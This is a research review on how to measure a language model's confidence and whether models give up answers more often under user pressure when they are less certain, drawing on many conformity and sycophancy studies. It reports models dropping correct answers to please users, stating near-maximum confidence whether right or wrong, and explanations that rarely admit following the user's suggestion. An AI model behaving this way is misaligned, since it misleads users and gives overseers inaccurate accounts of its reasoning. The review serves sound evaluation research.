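An option probability is the probability of a token, not the probability that a claim is true, so using it to measure belief requires an extra assumption. The simple versions of that assumption all have problems. Option probabilities can also disagree with other measures of a model's confidence, so researchers can't substitute one measure for another. The model could still have a single belief that each measure tracks imperfectly.

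### From tokens to propositions

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is fairly sure of it, and would be just as sure if the question were worded differently. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who describe a model's confidence generally mean a credence in this literal sense. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about how sure they are, and calibrated figures wouldn't be enough for that, because a model could produce them by imitating a well-calibrated person.

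Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, though they consider the evidence inconclusive. Their objection to output probabilities applies even if models do have them. A credence is about a proposition, but a model's output gives probabilities to tokens such as "Yes". A researcher needs a "bridge principle" to get from one to the other, and Keeling and Street examine three, using the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" These invented figures show how the principles differ:

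| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "sure" or "absolutely" | 0.15 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.20 |
| "probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.03 |

The simple bridge principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, written cr(X), where X is the proposition that Fincher directed the film:

cr(X) = p("Yes") = 0.50

The idea is that a model's readiness to affirm a claim indicates its confidence in it. But "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the claim too, and there is no good reason to count only one of the words. The additive bridge principle therefore counts them all:

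cr(X) = Σ p(t), over every token t that means yes = 0.65

By the same rule, the credence that Fincher did not direct the film is 0.20. The two credences add up to 0.85, when a claim and its denial should add up to 1. The normalised bridge principle fixes this by leaving out every token that means neither yes nor no:

cr(X) = p(yes tokens) / [p(yes tokens) + p(no tokens)] = 0.65 / 0.85 = 0.76

Leaving out "triangle" is easy to justify because it expresses no attitude to the claim. The formula also leaves out "probably", which does express an attitude. Including "probably" would mean combining the word's probability with the degree of confidence it conveys, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this.

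The choice matters little in this example. If "probably" conveys a confidence between 0.6 and 0.9, the overall figure is between 0.74 and 0.78. The choice matters much more for a model that usually hedges. A model that assigns 0.98 to "probably", 0.019 to "Yes" and 0.001 to "No" has a credence of 0.95 under the normalised principle, although it would almost always answer "probably".

### Rewording and temperature

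A principle that handled every token would still have to account for the question's wording. "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" asks about the same proposition as the original question, but a model can give different probabilities for the two wordings. If the probabilities are 0.76 and 0.60, the principle has to specify which is the credence. A researcher could average over many wordings. Keeling and Street mention a similar idea, but say there would need to be a theoretical reason to expect the result to match the credence.

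Temperature raises another problem, because a model's credences, if it has any, should depend on the model, but the researcher chooses the temperature. Keeling and Street accept the reply that a temperature of 1 is not arbitrary, because it is typically the value used in training, when the model's probabilities are corrected against real text. For repeated answers, the matching choice is to sample without truncation (a top-p of 1), which preserves the probabilities the model learned. Keeling and Street still see no positive reason to expect that distribution to reflect credences.

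Their reply works best for base models, because later training on rewards changes the learned probabilities. The reply is also a reason against using fitted temperatures, such as Kumaran and colleagues' 3.3, to measure credence. Fitting adjusts the probabilities to match the model's accuracy, but a model that misjudges its own reliability might have quite different credences.

### What a fixed list of options changes

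Conformity studies avoid most of the trouble with synonyms by using multiple choice. Hedges like "probably" mostly disappear too, but only because the prompt gives the model no way to express doubt.

Listing the options also makes the probability conditional on the list. At best, 0.83 on B is the model's credence that Peterhouse is the oldest college, given that one of the four options is right. A model with a high credence in a college missing from the list could still put 0.83 on B as the most likely of the four.

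An even bigger problem is that the same credence can lead to different choices. Two people might both be 60% sure of B, but one always picks the likelier answer and so chooses B every time, while the other chooses B six times in ten. If a researcher used the frequency of their answers to estimate their credence, the estimate would be 60% for the second person, which is right, but 100% for the first. Training that rewards right answers pushes a model towards always picking the likelier answer, so a tuned model that gives B a probability of 0.97 could have a credence well below 0.97.

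Researchers can study option probabilities without assuming that they express beliefs. Atwell and colleagues call the probabilities in their BASIL framework "behavioral commitments" and assume nothing about internal states, although they use percentages that the model writes out, not token probabilities. A study of option probabilities could take the same position and report only that models switch answers more often when two options have nearly equal probabilities. It couldn't then claim that a model gave up an answer it believed, which is what many people mean when they call a model sycophantic.

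### Belief as a role in behaviour

Another way to defend talk of belief is to ask whether something in the model does the work that beliefs do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal representation of truth. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
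- Coherence: it is logically consistent and stays the same when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way an agent relies on beliefs, to produce its output.

No single standard is enough to establish that a model believes something. Herrmann and Levinstein tested classifiers that other researchers had trained to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal states. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the classifiers had learned something other than truth. Coherence isn't enough either, because a model's representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

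The standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are meant for internal representations, so they apply only by analogy to option probabilities, which are outputs. Option probabilities do fairly well on accuracy, since they usually rank right answers above wrong ones. They do worse on coherence, because rewording a question or reordering its options can change them. Their results on uniformity are mixed, because their AUROC varies considerably between sets of questions. They meet the standard of use only trivially, because they determine which answer letter the model outputs. A more demanding test would be whether they also predict what the model recommends or which bets it accepts.

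Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one point in a conversation should relate to its later beliefs. A conformity study needs an answer because it compares replies before and after an objection. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that model beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals. If so, the certainty measured before the objection might describe a belief the model no longer has afterward.

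In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour fits a single degree of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating on a five-point scale, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

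Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number per case, z, from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For decisions, they assumed that the log odds of acting rise in a straight line with the log odds of z:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × ln[z / (1 − z)], with b above 0

Here p is the probability that the model acts, and a and b are fitted separately for each prompt. For the most capable models, ordering pairs of cases by z was correct 80% to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. It was much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the results. In the most capable models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of z. Keeling and Street had objected to stated confidence because any one report is a random draw from several that the model might have given, but this seems to matter little for the most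 capable models.

The results support the view that capable models have beliefs, at least in decisions of this kind. They don't show that option probabilities measure those beliefs, because Smolin and Wilder used sampled replies. In two models that reasoned before giving a probability, about half the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences in the model's reasoning. Such a belief may therefore belong more to one conversation than to the model in general.

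### Four measures in one conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared four measures of confidence on the same conversations. The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B answering 200 trivia questions without answer options. The measures were:

- Verbalized confidence: a figure that the model states.
- Answer likelihood: the exponential of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the closest of the four to an option probability.
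- A frozen probe: a small classifier that reads the model's internal states. It computes 1 / (1 + exp(−v·h)), where h is the standardized average state over the answer's tokens and v is a set of weights. Tran fitted the weights to predict whether first answers were right, then left them unchanged for the rest of the conversation.
- P(True): the probability the model gives to "true" when it has to judge its own answer true or false.

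After the first answer, the user asked again, agreed, or objected and named a different answer. The table shows the average change in each measure:

| Measure | Asked again | Agreed | Suggested a wrong answer | Suggested the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Answer likelihood | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Frozen probe | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
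| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

The model's first answer was right on 119 questions and wrong on 81. Asking again corrected none of the wrong answers, while supplying the right answer corrected 65. An objection that named a wrong answer made the model change 30 of its right answers, and stating the wrong answer without an objection made it change 77. An objection that named no alternative made it change 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones.

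Verbalized confidence fell after each of the four messages, even when accuracy rose to 84.5%. Tran links this fall to the number of turns, and the rise in likelihood to how fluently the model repeats itself. The probe's score rose by 0.38 when the model kept a wrong answer after being asked again, and by 0.64 when it switched from a wrong answer to the right one. The score therefore tracked which answer the model settled on more closely than which answer was correct. On average, P(True) barely changed except when the user suggested a wrong answer. It fell by 0.85 on questions where the model then switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

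The ranking of the measures as predictors of correctness also changed when the user suggested a wrong answer. Before the user's message, the AUROC was about 0.85 for likelihood, the probe and P(True), and 0.56 for verbalized confidence. Afterward, it was 0.86 for P(True), 0.73 for verbalized confidence, 0.65 for the probe and 0.63 for likelihood.

Much of this pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. On questions the probe had not been fitted to, its output still rose clearly on that model's persistent errors, by 0.32. It also rose on Llama-3-8B's, by 0.20, once Tran had removed stray text from the answers, but the result did not hold up on four other models. Tran therefore limits the main claim about the probe to Qwen2.5-7B. The consistent fall in verbalized confidence also appeared only in that model. The measures disagreed in the other models too, but in different ways. Neither of Tran's two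 preregistered hypotheses was confirmed, so the comparison of measures is exploratory.

### Can one belief produce conflicting measurements?

Tran argues that if two measures respond to different messages and disagree about the same conversation, they "cannot both estimate a single latent conversational confidence". This is right if an estimate has to be free of other influences. Otherwise, two measures can disagree and still estimate the same quantity, as two thermometers measuring the same air temperature can when the sun is shining on one of them.

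Random noise would mostly cancel out over 200 questions, so it couldn't produce the averages in the table, but a systematic influence could. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.70 in its answer, and verbalized confidence and likelihood both start at 0.70. The user then asks again, which gives the model no new information. Verbalized confidence falls to 0.60 because it tends to drop as a conversation gets longer, and likelihood rises to 0.84 because the answer is now in the conversation and easy to repeat. Both changes match Tran's averages, although the credence is still 0.70. The results therefore show that at least one of the measures is distorted, and perhaps all of them, but they don't show that the model has no credence.

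The measures can also diverge because the answer has changed. If a model switches from Peterhouse to King's, its second P(True) is the probability it gives that King's is correct. A fall of 0.85 could then mean that the model still favors Peterhouse and has given an answer it would judge false, much as some of Asch's subjects went along with a majority that had not convinced them. A stable belief would explain this well, but the evidence is limited. It comes from 30 questions and one model, and P(True) is itself only another model output.

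Measures of confidence may disagree partly because some of them barely work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Stated confidence that hardly varies will disagree with any measure that does vary, whatever the model believes. The wording of the prompt also matters, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most tests of verbalized confidence use only one wording. Small samples also make it harder to tell which measure is best. Ding compared three measures on 50 hard science questions. Agreement between repeated answers correlated most strongly with correctness, but verbalized confidence was better for deciding which questions to decline, and all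 the differences were within the margin of error.

Three of Tran's measures did equally well before the user objected, which is somewhat reassuring for studies of conformity because they measure certainty at that point. But measures with equal AUROCs can still rank the questions differently, so a researcher would need to check how closely the measures agree on each question.

### Stated confidence and later commitment

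Kumaran tested more directly whether stated confidence and option probabilities are noisy measures of the same thing. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer and had to either commit to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or reply "I don't know." The model wasn't told about this choice in the first stage.

Across eight models, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. In the four models tested without reasoning, the average difference for option probabilities was about 0.015, which could easily be chance.

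A gap like this could appear even if stated confidence were only a judgement about truth. If a model commits whenever its confidence is above some level, confidence will predict the decision very well, even if it is a poor guide to the right answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could account for. If both were noisy measures of the same judgement, the remainder should predict nothing. Among the models without reasoning, it still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of the option probabilities that they shared with stated confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

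This is better evidence for two separate quantities than Tran's comparison, because it tests the noise explanation. But it depends on option probabilities containing nearly all the information about truth that stated confidence contains. The second quantity also need not be a second belief. Two models with the same credence could make different decisions if one is more cautious, so stated confidence may reflect caution as well as belief.

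Kumaran's results also make it harder to choose a measure of belief, because option probabilities do better on one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, accuracy, while stated confidence does better on another, use. In the models without reasoning, option probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the measures together could predict about correctness, while the stated measures added a median of 2%. For predicting the decision, the stronger of the two stated measures added a median of 34%, compared with 11% for option probabilities, and another 45% was common to both kinds of measure. Option probabilities had less of an advantage on accuracy in reasoning models, where stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make.

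The internal states of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar separation. Immediately after the model answered, before it saw the second prompt, a probe could predict its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Kumaran then shifted the model's internal state along a direction linked to stated confidence but not to option probabilities. Shifting it towards low confidence made the model decline to answer more often, so this part of its internal state can influence behaviour.

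Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular in a base version of Qwen2.5 7B. The relation changed when one prompt asked the model both to solve the problem and to rate its confidence. Researchers who want both an answer and a confidence rating may therefore do better to ask for them separately.

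### When the user suggests an answer

A user's suggestion can change both a model's answer and how reliable its confidence estimates are. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) compared models' answers with and without a suggestion. They estimated the chance that each answer was right in two ways, from a confidence rating the model generated and from the probability of the answer's tokens. They evaluated the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated chance and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

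In most conditions, user suggestions improved the Brier score, where lower is better. In one task, models read an unfinished conversation and predicted how it would end. When every suggestion was wrong, the Brier score based on token probabilities fell from 0.286 to 0.186. Sicilia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates generally remain reliable when users make suggestions.

A better (lower) Brier score after a suggestion doesn't show that the model has become a better judge of its own answers. The paper's explanation is that wrong suggestions made the models wrong much more consistently, which makes errors easier to predict. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 61.9% to 16.6%. Assigning every answer the model's average accuracy as its probability of being right would give a Brier score of 0.236 before the suggestions and 0.138 after, even though this method can't tell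 right answers from wrong ones.

A second score avoids this problem by measuring the improvement over always predicting the average accuracy. On exam-style questions, estimates from token probabilities improved on that baseline by only 2.0% to 6.5%, depending on how many of the suggestions were right. Sicilia and colleagues then let the conversion from token probability to the chance of being right depend on the kind of suggestion:

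ln[P / (1 − P)] = (α + cᵤ) × Z + (β + dᵤ)

P is the estimated chance that the answer is right, and Z is the logarithm of the answer's token probability. The subscript u is the kind of suggestion, such as none, a confident one or a hesitant one, and each kind has its own adjustments, c and d. The improvement over the baseline rose from 2.0% to 13.1% when every suggestion was right, but only from 6.5% to 7.3% when every suggestion was wrong.

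The models' explanations could not replace such an adjustment. In a sample of explanations from Qwen2 72B, half of which were written after the user suggested a wrong answer, only 1.5% mentioned relying on the user's suggestion.

The same token probability can mean different things before and after a user suggests an answer. If a model gives the answer King's a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.8 after the user proposes it, the suggestion has changed the model's output. The rise could reflect either a new belief about Cambridge or a tendency to repeat whatever answer the user has just named.

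## Do models conform more when they are less certain?

Most models drop an answer more often when they are less certain of it. The effect can be large. On moral questions, an objection from the user changed frontier models' answers about 40 percentage points more often when those answers had been mixed than when they had been unanimous. But the link is weak or absent for some models, tasks and kinds of objection. Even where it is clear on average, it may do little to explain why a model changed a particular answer.

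### Asch-style dialogues

Zhu and colleagues posted their study in 2024 and published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025. They describe it as the first to show that language models conform more when they are uncertain. In their version of Asch's experiment, one to nine other participants all gave the same wrong answer before the model answered. Zhu and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling could not change its answer.

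For factual questions, the researchers first asked the model each question with no other participants and kept only those it answered correctly. They reasoned that a wrong answer could mean either that the model had learned something false or that it had made the answer up. They then separated the remaining MMLU questions on which the model never adopted the majority's answer, whatever the size of the group, from those on which it did so at least once. Every model was initially more certain, as measured by log-probability, on the questions where it never switched (p < 0.001). If certainty had no connection with conformity, a difference at least that large would appear less than once in 1,000 tries.

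The pattern was similar on PopQA, a set of open trivia questions, where Zhu and colleagues measured certainty by how much repeated answers agreed. But no PopQA question was answered correctly at every group size, so they relaxed their definition of resistance, requiring only that the answer stay correct with up to seven other participants.

They also found that, across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the tuned Llama 3 8B's accuracy and conformity had a correlation of −0.777, so the model tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate. The correlation is strong, but it comes from one model and uses accuracy instead of certainty. It also compares subject averages, which hide differences between individual questions. A model could conform more in law than in geography even if its certainty barely predicted which law answers it would change.

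### A difference between groups and a prediction for one answer

A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the difference. With enough questions, a tiny difference in average certainty is statistically significant, even though the two groups overlap almost completely. The table shows this for two groups of equal size, assuming that certainty follows a bell curve with the same spread in both:

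| Difference between the averages, in standard deviations | Questions per group needed for p = 0.001 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 2,170 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | about 540 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | about 90 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | about 25 | 0.76 |

In the first row, certainty separates the two groups barely better than chance. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a study that used most of them could easily detect a difference that small. Zhu and colleagues plot the two distributions but give no effect size or AUROC. Their result is good evidence that certainty and conformity are connected, but the p-value doesn't measure how well certainty predicts whether a given answer will flip.

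*BrokenMath* (2025) asked models to prove false theorems. Qwen3-4B's solutions had higher confidence and lower entropy on average when it did not go along with the false statement, but the paper concludes that these measures are insufficient for identifying sycophancy. For o4-mini, stated confidence separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic solutions better than chance in one part of its range and worse than chance in another, so no single cut-off would have worked well. These figures describe confidence in a finished solution, not certainty measured before any pressure.

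### The lead and the push

Some link between certainty and conformity follows from arithmetic, as De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, and Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, both point out. They compare the model's own answer with the one the user suggests:

- Lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)
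- Push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model can switch to the answer a user suggests only if the user's opinion removes the original answer's whole lead over it. In the Cambridge example, the logits were 4 for Peterhouse, 2 for King's and 0 for Trinity, so Peterhouse leads King's by 2 and Trinity by 4. If the user's opinion reduces Peterhouse's lead over the suggested college by 2.5, the model switches when the user suggests King's but not when the user suggests Trinity.

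If the push were the same size on every question, the lead would perfectly predict which answers switch, even if the model took no account of its own uncertainty. A higher switch rate on uncertain questions therefore doesn't show that a model recognises its uncertainty and defers to someone who may know better.

Yao and colleagues measured how much the push varies. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to fully tuned ones, and put the sentence "I think the answer is X" before the question. They kept the questions each model had answered correctly and divided them into five equal groups by lead. The push differed between the groups by at most a factor of two or three, while the lead grew several-fold, so the switch rate fell steeply as the lead increased. The tuned models followed the wrong suggestion on 12% to 52% of questions overall, but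 on only a few percent in the group with the largest leads.

The size of the lead may also explain why Zhu and colleagues found less conformity in tuned models than in base models. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models on the same questions. Tuning increased the median lead of the right answer by 10.75 logits, and the switch rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. The tuned models changed fewer answers mainly because the right answer started with a larger lead. They were not detectably more resistant to pressure relative to the spread of their own leads.

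A larger average lead doesn't always reduce switching. When the user offered money for the wrong answer, tuning lowered the switch rate by only 0.7 percentage points, despite the same gain in lead. The tuned models kept their answer in 327 cases where the base models switched, but switched in 301 cases where the base models didn't. The switch rate depends on how many questions have a lead close to the size of the push, and the average lead can rise without changing that number much.

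### Frontier models near their boundary

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contains a question, the answer the model gave earlier, one line from the user and a request for a final answer. A matched control omits only the user's line. The effect of the line is the rate at which the model changes its answer with the line, minus the rate without it.

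Most of the replays use 240 short first-person accounts, which the model has to judge morally wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang don't treat either verdict as correct. They collected 21 answers to each account before any objection and computed how close the model was to its boundary, the point at which it would give each verdict half the time:

u = 1 − |2p̂ − 1|

Here p̂ is the share of the 21 answers that give one of the verdicts. u is 0 when all 21 agree, 0.38 when they split 17 to 4, and 0.95 when they split 11 to 10. Huang and Zhang count an account as near the boundary when u is at least 0.35, meaning at least four answers went against the majority.

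They pooled ten of the models and compared these accounts with the unanimous ones. When the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict, the rate of change rose by 39.7 percentage points more near the boundary than on the unanimous accounts (95% interval: 34.8 to 44.8). When the user said only "I don't think your answer is right", it rose by 36.5 points more (32.1 to 41.0). The difference was larger for Claude Sonnet 5. The fairly confident opinion raised its rate of change by 91.7 points on the ten accounts near its boundary, compared with 17.5 on the unanimous ones and 25.5 overall.

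Yet the unanimous accounts contributed 53% of the total effect for GPT-5 mini, 60% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 61% for Sonnet 5, the three models that the user's opinion moved most. The opinion had a smaller effect on each unanimous account than on each of the others, but between 175 and 223 of the 240 accounts were unanimous, depending on the model. For example, Sonnet 5 judged in all 21 answers that cleaning an open wound with water was acceptable. It gave the same verdict in the control, but changed it to "wrong" when the user was fairly confident that it was wrong.

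So uncertainty made a model much more likely to change an answer, but it was not necessary for a change. A model can give the same answer 21 times whether the probability of the other verdict is 0.13 (a lead of only 1.9) or 0.0001 (a lead of 9.2). The model may therefore have been only moderately certain on some of the unanimous accounts where it changed its answer.

### Where certainty stops predicting

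Some models hardly conform at all, so uncertainty can't predict their conformity. The two objections had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5 at any distance from its boundary, and GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays.

The same degree of uncertainty can also have very different effects on different tasks. Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic problems in which two counters change over many rounds and the model has to say whether one ends above or below a threshold. Near the boundary, the effect of the fairly confident opinion was 60.9 points smaller than on the moral accounts for GPT-5 mini and 64.9 points smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer to almost any arithmetic problem when the user disagreed, with effects of 68 to 75 points.

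Even on the same questions, how much a model conforms depends on the wording of the objection. On the moral accounts, the opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, while the plain "I don't think your answer is right" moved it by 4.7. Haiku 4.5 moved less after the opposing opinion (13.1 points) than after the plain objection (21.7). A model's uncertainty before the objection is the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference.

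Certainty most clearly fails to prevent conformity when the user replies to an answer the model has already given. Yao and colleagues sent the sentence "I think the answer is X" as a second message instead of placing it before the question. The tuned models then switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, and certainty made little difference for most of them. In the most certain group, all the tuned versions of OLMo 2 switched on every question, and the tuned Mistral and Llama 3.1 models switched on nearly all of them. Qwen2.5 was an exception, with a switch rate that fell from almost 100% in the least certain group to about a quarter in the most certain.

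Certainty made more difference when the second message was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which named no alternative. The fully tuned models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Yao and colleagues call the response to a named alternative "compliance", because a model that weighed the user's claim as evidence should keep its more certain answers more often. That is a fair criticism of a model that switches every time, but a uniform switch rate can also mean that the user's claim was strong enough to overturn even the most certain answers in the set. A weaker objection might have revealed a difference.

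The failure does not occur with every second message, since it did not occur with Huang and Zhang's objections, which also came after the model had answered. Guo and colleagues named a new option in the second message. In 27 of their 28 comparisons, models switched answers more often on questions they were uncertain about, though some differences were close to zero.

### Setting the uncertainty through the evidence

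All these studies look for uncertainty in the model's own answers, whereas *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* set it through the stated accuracy of a private clue and the advisers' decisions. The design comes from research on information cascades, in which people see others' decisions before making their own. The weights, for which 1 is ideal, differed between the three kinds of case:

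| Case | Stated accuracy of every source | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser | Followed own clue when the evidence was tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The paper concludes that high uncertainty makes models rely too heavily on other people. But each level of stated accuracy appears in only one kind of case, so the result could be due to the legal setting rather than the 55% accuracy. The medical and investment cases had almost the same stated accuracy, yet the weight on the model's own clue was about 50% higher in one than in the other, which suggests that the setting matters.

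A higher weight also doesn't mean that the advisers moved the models further. Advice from a source of accuracy q should shift the log-odds by ln[q / (1 − q)], which is 0.20 at 55% and 0.85 at 70%. Multiplying by the weights gives a shift of 0.31 per adviser in the legal cases and 0.60 in the investment cases. The models overreacted to the weaker advice, but it still moved their log-odds only about half as much as the stronger advice did.

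Setting the uncertainty has an advantage because the researcher decides which cases are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues find that models change their answers more often on uncertain questions, but those questions may also differ in subject, difficulty or the plausibility of the wrong options. An experiment that kept the same kind of case and lowered only the accuracy of the private clue could show that uncertainty itself increases conformity. The experiment discussed here also lowered the advisers' accuracy, which is a reason to trust them less.

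The disadvantage is that uncertainty in the evidence is different from a gap in the model's knowledge. A model can be quite certain that a clue is right 55% of the time. How it weighs that clue may not predict what it does when it has only partial knowledge of a fact, such as which Cambridge college is the oldest.

### Which questions and which controls

The studies also differ in the questions they kept and in what they compared the pressure with:

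| Study | Measure of certainty | Questions kept | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Log-probability of the option | Answered correctly at first | Dialogue in which the others give differing wrong answers |
| De Marez and colleagues | Lead over the suggested answer | Right answer preferred, and given at least once in 20 free replies | Personal details or a reward, with no answer named |
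| Yao and colleagues | Lead over the suggested answer | Answered correctly at first | A sentence that only mentions the option |
| Huang and Zhang | Split among 21 answers (16 for arithmetic) | All | Same conversation without the user's line |
| *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* | Accuracy stated in the prompt | All | Weights of an ideal reasoner |

Keeping only correct answers ensures that every switch to the suggested answer is a mistake. But it removes many of the questions on which the model is least certain, and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found consistently more sycophancy when the original answer was wrong. It also excludes cases in which a model corrects a wrong answer. On the arithmetic problems, the fairly confident opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones, mostly after it had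 redone the calculation, whereas Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

A control without pressure matters most for uncertain questions, because those answers can change without any social influence. If a model's answers split 11 to 10 and it answered afresh each time, about half of its second answers would differ from its first, compared with almost none on a unanimous question. The model would then seem to conform more on uncertain questions even if it ignored the user. In practice, each model was much more consistent than this on the moral accounts because its first answer was in the conversation. But on the longest arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection.

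Deleting the user's line removes these spontaneous changes from the estimate, but it also removes any mention of the other answer. De Marez and colleagues' controls, which produced switch rates below 1%, didn't name an answer either. When Yao and colleagues added only "One of the listed options is X" before the question, it had between half and all of the effect of attributing the answer to a professor. Much of what looks like deference in a single prompt may therefore come from the model having just read the option's letter, and less influence from any source is enough to change an uncertain model's answer.

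## Does dividing certain from uncertain answers separate sycophancy from doubt?

Dividing questions by certainty can show that a model switches answers more often in one group than in the other, but not why it switches in either. Guo and colleagues nevertheless use such a split to attribute switching away from certain answers to sycophancy, and the extra switching on uncertain questions to doubt. Other experiments from 2026 undermine the first claim, because models also abandoned near-certain answers when nobody was said to support the alternative. The second claim needs a control that the study lacks, because uncertain answers can change without any influence.

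### How MUSE divides the answers

Guo and colleagues call their method MUSE, for Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation. In the first stage, a model answers a ten-option question many times, and the researchers compute the entropy, H, from how often it chooses each option. The question sets covered medical diagnosis (921 questions), treatment (631), economics (844) and business (789). Six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters answered each question 100 times. GPT-5.4 received 300 questions from each set and answered each one 50 times.

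In the second stage, the researchers cut each question to four options, the right answer and three wrong ones picked at random. After the model chooses one, they add another random wrong answer and ask the model for a final choice between its first answer and the new option. For example, a model that picked Peterhouse from four Cambridge colleges might then have to choose between Peterhouse and Downing. Because the new option is always wrong, switching never corrects a mistake.

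MUSE counts a switch as "pure sycophancy" if H was 0 in the first stage, and as "uncertainty-driven conformity" if H was above 0. These are the average switch rates of the seven models:

| Questions | H = 0 | H above 0 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 10.6 |
| Treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 10.6 |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 27.5 |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.7 |

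The difference in switch rate between certain and uncertain answers varied widely across models. Llama 3.3 70B's switch rate on economics rose from 7.0% when H was 0 to 77.2% when it was above 0. But its rate on all 844 economics questions was 9.9%, which implies that it was uncertain on only about 35 of them. Without Llama, the average difference on economics falls from 27.5 points to 20.4. In a few cases there was practically no difference: −0.3 points for Olmo 3.1 32B on business, +0.1 for the same model on treatment, and +0.2 for Granite 4.1 30B on diagnosis. GPT-5.4's difference on diagnosis was also small, at 1.4 points.

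Less certain models don't necessarily conform more. The published rates imply that Gemma 3 27B had zero entropy on about 90% of the diagnosis questions and Olmo on about 40%. Yet Gemma switched answers on 41.0% of all the diagnosis questions and Olmo on only 13.1%, so a larger share of uncertain questions can't explain why Gemma switched more.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the usual measures overestimate sycophancy by counting every switch. If we accept their labels, the average overestimate is small. Across the four sets of questions, the switch rate for all questions was 2.1 to 3.0 points higher than at zero entropy, and the largest gap for any one model was 6.5 points. The split matters more for what it implies about causes, since Guo and colleagues want developers to reduce sycophancy by changing alignment training and to reduce uncertainty by improving the training data and the model.

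### Zero entropy and certainty

An entropy of zero means that every reply gave the same answer. If an answer has probability p, the chance that k replies all give it is pᵏ:

| Probability of the answer | All 50 replies agree | All 100 agree | All 1,000 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% | 0.6% | below 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 37% | below 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 90% | 37% |

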